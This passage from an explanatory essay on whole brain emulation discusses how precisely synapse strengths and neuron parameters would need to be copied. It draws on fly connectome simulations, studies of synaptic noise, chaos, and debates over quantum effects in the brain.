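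These fluctuations are hard to reconcile with the closely matched pairs. If each spine's volume changes at random by 10% a day, the typical change after n days is 10% × √n, which passes the corrected 12% error in less than two days and reaches 26% in a week. Two spines with the same history would soon stop matching unless their shared activity kept bringing them back together. Perhaps it does, or perhaps spines in a living brain fluctuate less than those in a dish. Seventeen pairs from three rats are too few to tell which. In 2016, Roman Dvorkin and Noam Ziv followed such pairs in cultures of cortical neurons and concluded that processes unrelated to activity contributed at least as much to changes in size as activity did.

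Karbowski and Urban are among the researchers who have concluded that memories cannot depend on the exact size of single synapses. They place long-term memory in the whole population of connections. They found that the distribution of spine lengths and head diameters in the human hippocampus looks much the same at age 2 as at 71, even though individual spines appear and disappear. But a copy would need more than the right distribution, because shuffling the weights of an artificial network preserves their distribution and still destroys what the network has learned.

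### What a copy would have to record

If a brain keeps its memories while its synapses fluctuate by 10% or 20%, a copy with random errors of that size should keep them too. This argument is better than the one about noisy conductances because the original brain's synapses go through lasting changes in their average strength all the time. In the noisy conductance case, nobody had shown that the network could tolerate such a change.

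The argument has limits. A living brain has time to correct gradual changes through further activity, whereas a copy would start with all its errors at once, on top of whatever fluctuations the original had at that moment. The argument also applies only to independent errors. If the chemicals that preserve the tissue shrank every spine by 10%, or if the copyist used the wrong rule for converting size into strength, the errors would add up across the thousands of synapses on a neuron. And if the stable, large spines hold most of the long-term memories, the rapid turnover of small ones is weak evidence of how precisely the large ones have to be copied.

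The number of distinguishable synapse sizes doesn't show how much information the brain uses, because the variety could be mostly noise. Karbowski and Urban found more entropy in the lengths of spines (4 to 5 bits) than in their volumes. But Bartol and colleagues found that the length of a spine's neck hardly matched within pairs of synapses that connect the same axon to the same dendrite, which should have similar histories of activity. Much of the variety in length therefore seems unrelated to the synapse's history.

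A synapse may store less information than its number of sizes suggests, even if those sizes are reliable. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, modelled a neuron that learns a stream of patterns and later has to distinguish them from patterns it has not seen. Each pattern it learns partly overwrites the earlier ones. A synapse with two states could hold one bit, but in this task it stored at most about 0.115 bits. Adding more states helped at first and then made no further difference. The result depends on the task and on how the synapses learn, so it is not a measurement of real synapses, but it does show that a synapse with 26 sizes might contribute far less than 4.7 bits to memory.

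A copy that reproduced the size of every synapse could still be inaccurate, because a synapse's strength depends on the number and condition of its receptors and other proteins, most of which don't show up in ordinary electron microscope images. Some of this molecular state affects how the synapse changes later rather than how it responds now. Bartol and colleagues mention synaptic tagging, in which an input too weak to cause a lasting change leaves a temporary mark. If a stronger input reaches a neighbouring synapse within about an hour, the marked synapse also undergoes a lasting change. Two synapses could therefore have the same size and the same response to a spike, but only the marked one would go on to store a memory.

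## How precise must the parameters of a brain simulation be?

Synapse strengths are only some of the numbers a brain simulation needs. Each synapse also has a sign, depending on whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Neurons differ in how easily they fire and how fast they recover. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread through the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons respond. There are also rules that govern how synapses change with use.

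How precise a parameter must be depends on how close the neuron is to a tipping point. In a leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a neuron, the voltage v rises with the input g and leaks back towards a resting level:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and v resets. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) sets the resting level at −52 millivolts, the threshold at −45 millivolts and T at 20 milliseconds. A spike arriving through one excitatory synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to g, which fades within a few milliseconds. Solving the equation shows that this raises v by at most 0.043 millivolts, so about 162 synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire. An error that makes every synapse 10% too weak would stop the neuron from firing if 170 synapses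 were active, but not if 200 were.

### Levels of detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list eleven levels of detail at which one might simulate a brain. Level 1 replaces parts of the brain with programs that do the same job, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Integrate-and-fire models belong to level 4. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules.

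In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two expected a coarser model to work, and two thought that the first simulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes (levels 8 and 9). They gave these opinions long before anyone could test a model of a whole brain.

The proposal depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect larger ones only through a few summary quantities. A computer has this property, since one can predict its logic without following every electron, but a turbulent fluid does not. If the brain lacks scale separation, a simulation cannot leave out the fine detail, however precise its other parameters are.

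Brain emulation has two standards of success. A species-generic emulation does what any healthy human brain can do, while an individual emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Both copy behaviour, but an individual emulation is much harder to test.

### What researchers can measure

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers now have several complete connectomes, or wiring maps, of adult fruit flies. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

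The other parameters are harder to obtain. Electron microscope images contain little information about transmitters, receptors and ion channels. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Data sets that combine the wiring and the activity of the same individual are very rare, and most models leave out neuromodulators. Modellers therefore have to guess many parameters or fit them to other data.

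### Disturbing a model of the fly brain

Shiu and colleagues used the same parameters for all 127,400 neurons in their model of a fly's brain. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two neurons, and its sign on a prediction of each neuron's transmitter. They fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

They then compared the model with experiments on feeding and grooming, many of which used light to activate or silence particular neurons in living flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 comparisons. This figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts behavior, because 106 of the comparisons tested whether activating a type of neuron makes the fly extend its proboscis (its feeding tube), and usually it doesn't. The model was right in 95% of those 106 comparisons, but always answering no would have been right in 87% of them. On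 the remaining comparisons, the model was right 84% of the time.

The wiring mattered. With the correct weights, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the team shuffled the weights at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations.

Changing the strengths in a uniform way did much less harm:

| Change to the model | Correct predictions |
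|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| All synapses 30% weaker | 85% |
| All synapses 30% stronger | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% weaker | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 89% |

When the team made all synapses weaker or stronger, they also adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Those tests therefore show that the overall scale matters little, not that each synapse can have its own 30% error. But independent errors would partly cancel. If 50 neurons contribute equally to a neuron's input and each connection is independently off by 30%, the total is typically off by 30% / √50, or about 4%.

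Giving connections the wrong sign had a larger effect. The transmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and the model treats it as inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the share of neuron types that wrongly triggered the proboscis rose from 1% to 16%.

More accurate synapse strengths would not have corrected all of the model's errors. For example, it wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea was unnecessary for feeding, probably because Usnea acts through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

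### When wiring leaves the activity open

The same wiring can produce opposite behaviour in a neuron, depending on the other parameters. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome supplied the relative strengths of about 1.5 million connections. That left 734 unknown parameters: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each kind of connection. The team fitted these by training the network to detect motion in videos, and repeated the training to obtain 50 models.

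Taken together, the models correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. But their predictions differed for a cell type called T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies. In some models it preferred upward motion, in others downward motion, and in a third group neither. The average error on the training task differed by only 0.4% between the upward and downward groups, so performance was a poor guide to which was right. Measuring T4c's preference in a real fly shows which group is right, and it also identifies the models with the correct responses in two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

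Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how much rough estimates of the weights help. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct the activity of single neurons from the wiring and the task. The median correlation between the reconstructed and original activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. Adding noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 in every case. Imprecise weights were therefore much better than none, although training could correct some of their errors.

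Recording the activity of a few neurons can make up for many missing measurements of neurons' properties. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, gave a "student" network the exact wiring of a "teacher" but not the properties of its neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. They then trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons. When they recorded enough neurons, the student also predicted the activity of the others far better than chance, but a student trained without the wiring did not.

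The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity rather than the network's size. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns that make up the activity. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is a combination of three underlying signals, it has three dimensions. The teacher networks included models based on the wiring of a young fly's movement circuit and an adult fly's sense of direction. Activity in a whole human brain probably has far more dimensions, so the number of neurons to record could still be large.

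### A whole fly without training

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the parameters of Shiu and colleagues in a larger model, with 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord. In a simulated body, the model reached 95% of the odour sources it had to find among obstacles. When the team shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections and their signs, the model reached 18%. A random walk reached 7%. The team wrote the rules that turn neural activity into steps and turns, but they used the same rules for the shuffled network, so the rules cannot explain the difference between the original and shuffled networks.

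Outside the body, the model did less well. The team tested 15 pathways with known roles, and only seven passed without qualification. In one pathway, a neuron called the giant fibre should trigger an escape jump, but it failed to activate the jump muscle's motor neuron because the two communicate mainly through an electrical junction that the connectome does not include. The pathway worked once the team added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

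The model's sense of smell also needed a correction. In real flies, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which represent smells in a memory centre called the mushroom body. In the model, an odour activated 68% of them, and different odours activated nearly the same cells. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength lowered the median to 6.8%.

The model needed this correction to form a memory specific to one odour. Before the correction, training on one odour weakened the mushroom body's responses to that odour and a second one equally. Afterwards, when the two odours activated entirely different receptor types, the second response weakened only 28% as much as the first. An error shared across one class of synapse can therefore ruin a function even if every connection is mapped correctly.

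Realistic behaviour is weak evidence that a model's parameters are correct if other parts of the model can learn. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained artificial network. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although the connectome came from an animal without legs. Many fly-brain demonstrations that spread online in 2026 have a similar problem. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of those whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from the senses to movement.

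### Different parameters, same rhythm

In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. The versions differed in the strengths of their synapses and the properties of their three model neurons. About 450,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, and some of these had very different parameters from one another.

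This suggests that a copy could have large errors and still work, but the errors would have to offset one another, since about 98% of the versions failed. Suppose a rhythm requires two conductances whose product is 4. An animal with values of 1 and 4 has the right rhythm, as does one with 4 and 1. Averaging the two animals gives 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so the rhythm is wrong. A modeller who uses average values for each type of neuron could therefore build a circuit that would not work in any of the animals measured.

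Circuits with the same rhythm may also respond differently when conditions change. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) notes that neurons with very different parameters can behave alike in isolation but respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. To show that a copy will keep working, researchers would have to test it under varied conditions, such as different temperatures or neuromodulators.

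### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, so a brain very plausibly contains chaotic activity. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated from experiments that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to.

Greater precision delays the divergence only briefly. If the difference between a brain and its copy doubled every 10 milliseconds, a difference of one part in a million would reach full size after 20 doublings, or 0.2 seconds. A copy a thousand times more precise would take only ten more doublings, or 0.1 seconds longer.

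No practical copy could match such a brain spike for spike for long, which rules out a functional copy. A behavioural copy may still be possible, because the original brain's activity would also have been different if a few ions had moved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise and chaos.

Errors in parameters can be worse than errors in the starting state, because they can change that range. A standard example is the equation

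next x = r × x × (1 − x)

In the logistic map, each value x is followed by rx(1 − x). With r = 3.83, x settles into a cycle of 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957 from almost any starting value between 0 and 1. With r = 3.82, only 0.3% lower, x varies chaotically, and choosing the starting value more precisely would not restore the cycle. Most small parameter changes have much milder effects, but a small error in a parameter does not always cause a small change in behaviour.

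### Is the brain's own noise a good enough standard?

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a copy whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise would be practically indistinguishable from the original. This standard is reasonable if the errors behave like the noise, but measurement errors often don't.

As with a noisy conductance, averaging reduces the noise but not a fixed error. A single response of synapse A in the previous section is typically off by 80%, but the average of 64 responses is off by only 10%. If a copy's synapse is permanently 10% too strong, then after a few hundred spikes that error is larger than the noise left in the average. The copy's errors therefore have to be small compared with the noise that remains after the brain has averaged over time, which is a much stricter standard than the noise in a single response.

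Errors that many synapses share are even more dangerous. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 excitatory inputs of 0.1 and 950 inhibitory inputs of the same size. The total is 100 − 95 = 5. If every input has an independent error of 20%, the total is typically off by about 0.9. If all the inhibitory inputs are instead 5% too weak, the total rises from 5 to 9.75.

When Shiu and colleagues changed the strength of inhibition in their model by 50%, its accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points. This seems to contradict this example, but their test probably underestimates how much the balance matters. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, whereas a living brain is active all the time.

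A simulation might correct some of these errors if it included the rules by which the brain adjusts its synapses. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues found that neurons in culture strengthen or weaken all their excitatory synapses by a common factor after long changes in activity. Such a rule could compensate for a neuron whose inputs are all 10% too strong. It could not correct errors in the ratios between inputs, because multiplying all the inputs by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged.

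### One individual's memories

Shiu and colleagues took their model's wiring from one fly and tested its predictions on others. The predictions were accurate, which shows that individual differences matter little for these reflexes, so the same tests could not reveal whether a model had preserved anything a particular fly had learned.

Mapping errors may hide these individual differences. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine versions of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, taken from four flies. Five of the versions came from the same fly and differed in only one data-processing step. The circuits had between 409 and 434 neurons, but the number of connections ranged from 15,440 to 28,942. Differences due to reconstruction were comparable to differences between flies and large enough to break trained models of the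 circuit.

A simulation may need less exact wiring to reproduce a brain's coarse behaviour than to reproduce how it handles specific information. In a model of a fly larva's brain, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) found that the number and strength of connections govern the overall response, while the exact wiring governs where inputs go and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body.

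How precisely synapses must be copied to preserve a memory depends on how many of them store it. Suppose that learning weakened a group of synapses by 30%, and that a copy has an independent error of 30% in each. If the memory depends on the average of 100 synapses, the error in the average is only 3%, and the memory survives. If it depends on a single synapse, the error is as large as the change made by learning. Nobody knows how widely most human memories are spread, so we cannot infer from the fly results how precise a copy of a person would have to be.

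### Could quantum detail make a brain uncopyable?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, raised a different objection in his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Chaos might amplify a microscopic quantum event, such as one that affects whether an ion channel opens, until it changes what a person does. If so, nobody could copy all the details that determine the person's future choices, because the no-cloning theorem rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson presents this as speculation that biologists could refute, for example by finding that the brain has a clean digital level like a computer's.

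The physicist Max Tegmark had earlier argued against a role for quantum coherence in the brain. A quantum computer needs superpositions, in which a system is in a combination of several states. Contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. In 2000, Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural signals take a millisecond or more, at least ten billion times longer. In 2002, Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski disputed some of his assumptions and estimated that superpositions in microtubules, which are structures inside neurons, could last up to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still less than a millisecond.

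Tegmark and Aaronson do not really conflict. Tegmark's estimate counts against theories in which the brain computes with long-lasting superpositions, such as the one Hameroff developed with Roger Penrose. Aaronson's argument doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer, because chaos can amplify the result of a quantum event even if the event loses its coherence almost at once. Tegmark's estimate does make it unlikely that a quantum state could stay coherent for long inside the brain, but one could arrive from outside, for instance with a photon.

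Even if Aaronson is right about the amplification, a copy might not need the original quantum states. If a channel opens at random with a probability of 30%, a simulation can open it at random with the same probability. The copy would then sometimes choose differently from the original, but its choices would have the same statistical pattern. Aaronson replies that some of these states might have no known probabilities, because they trace back undisturbed to the beginning of the universe. There is no evidence that such states influence the brain, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell their effects from ordinary randomness by observing behaviour. The objection also gives little reason to think that a person's memories can't be copied, because synapse strengths depend on large numbers of molecules.
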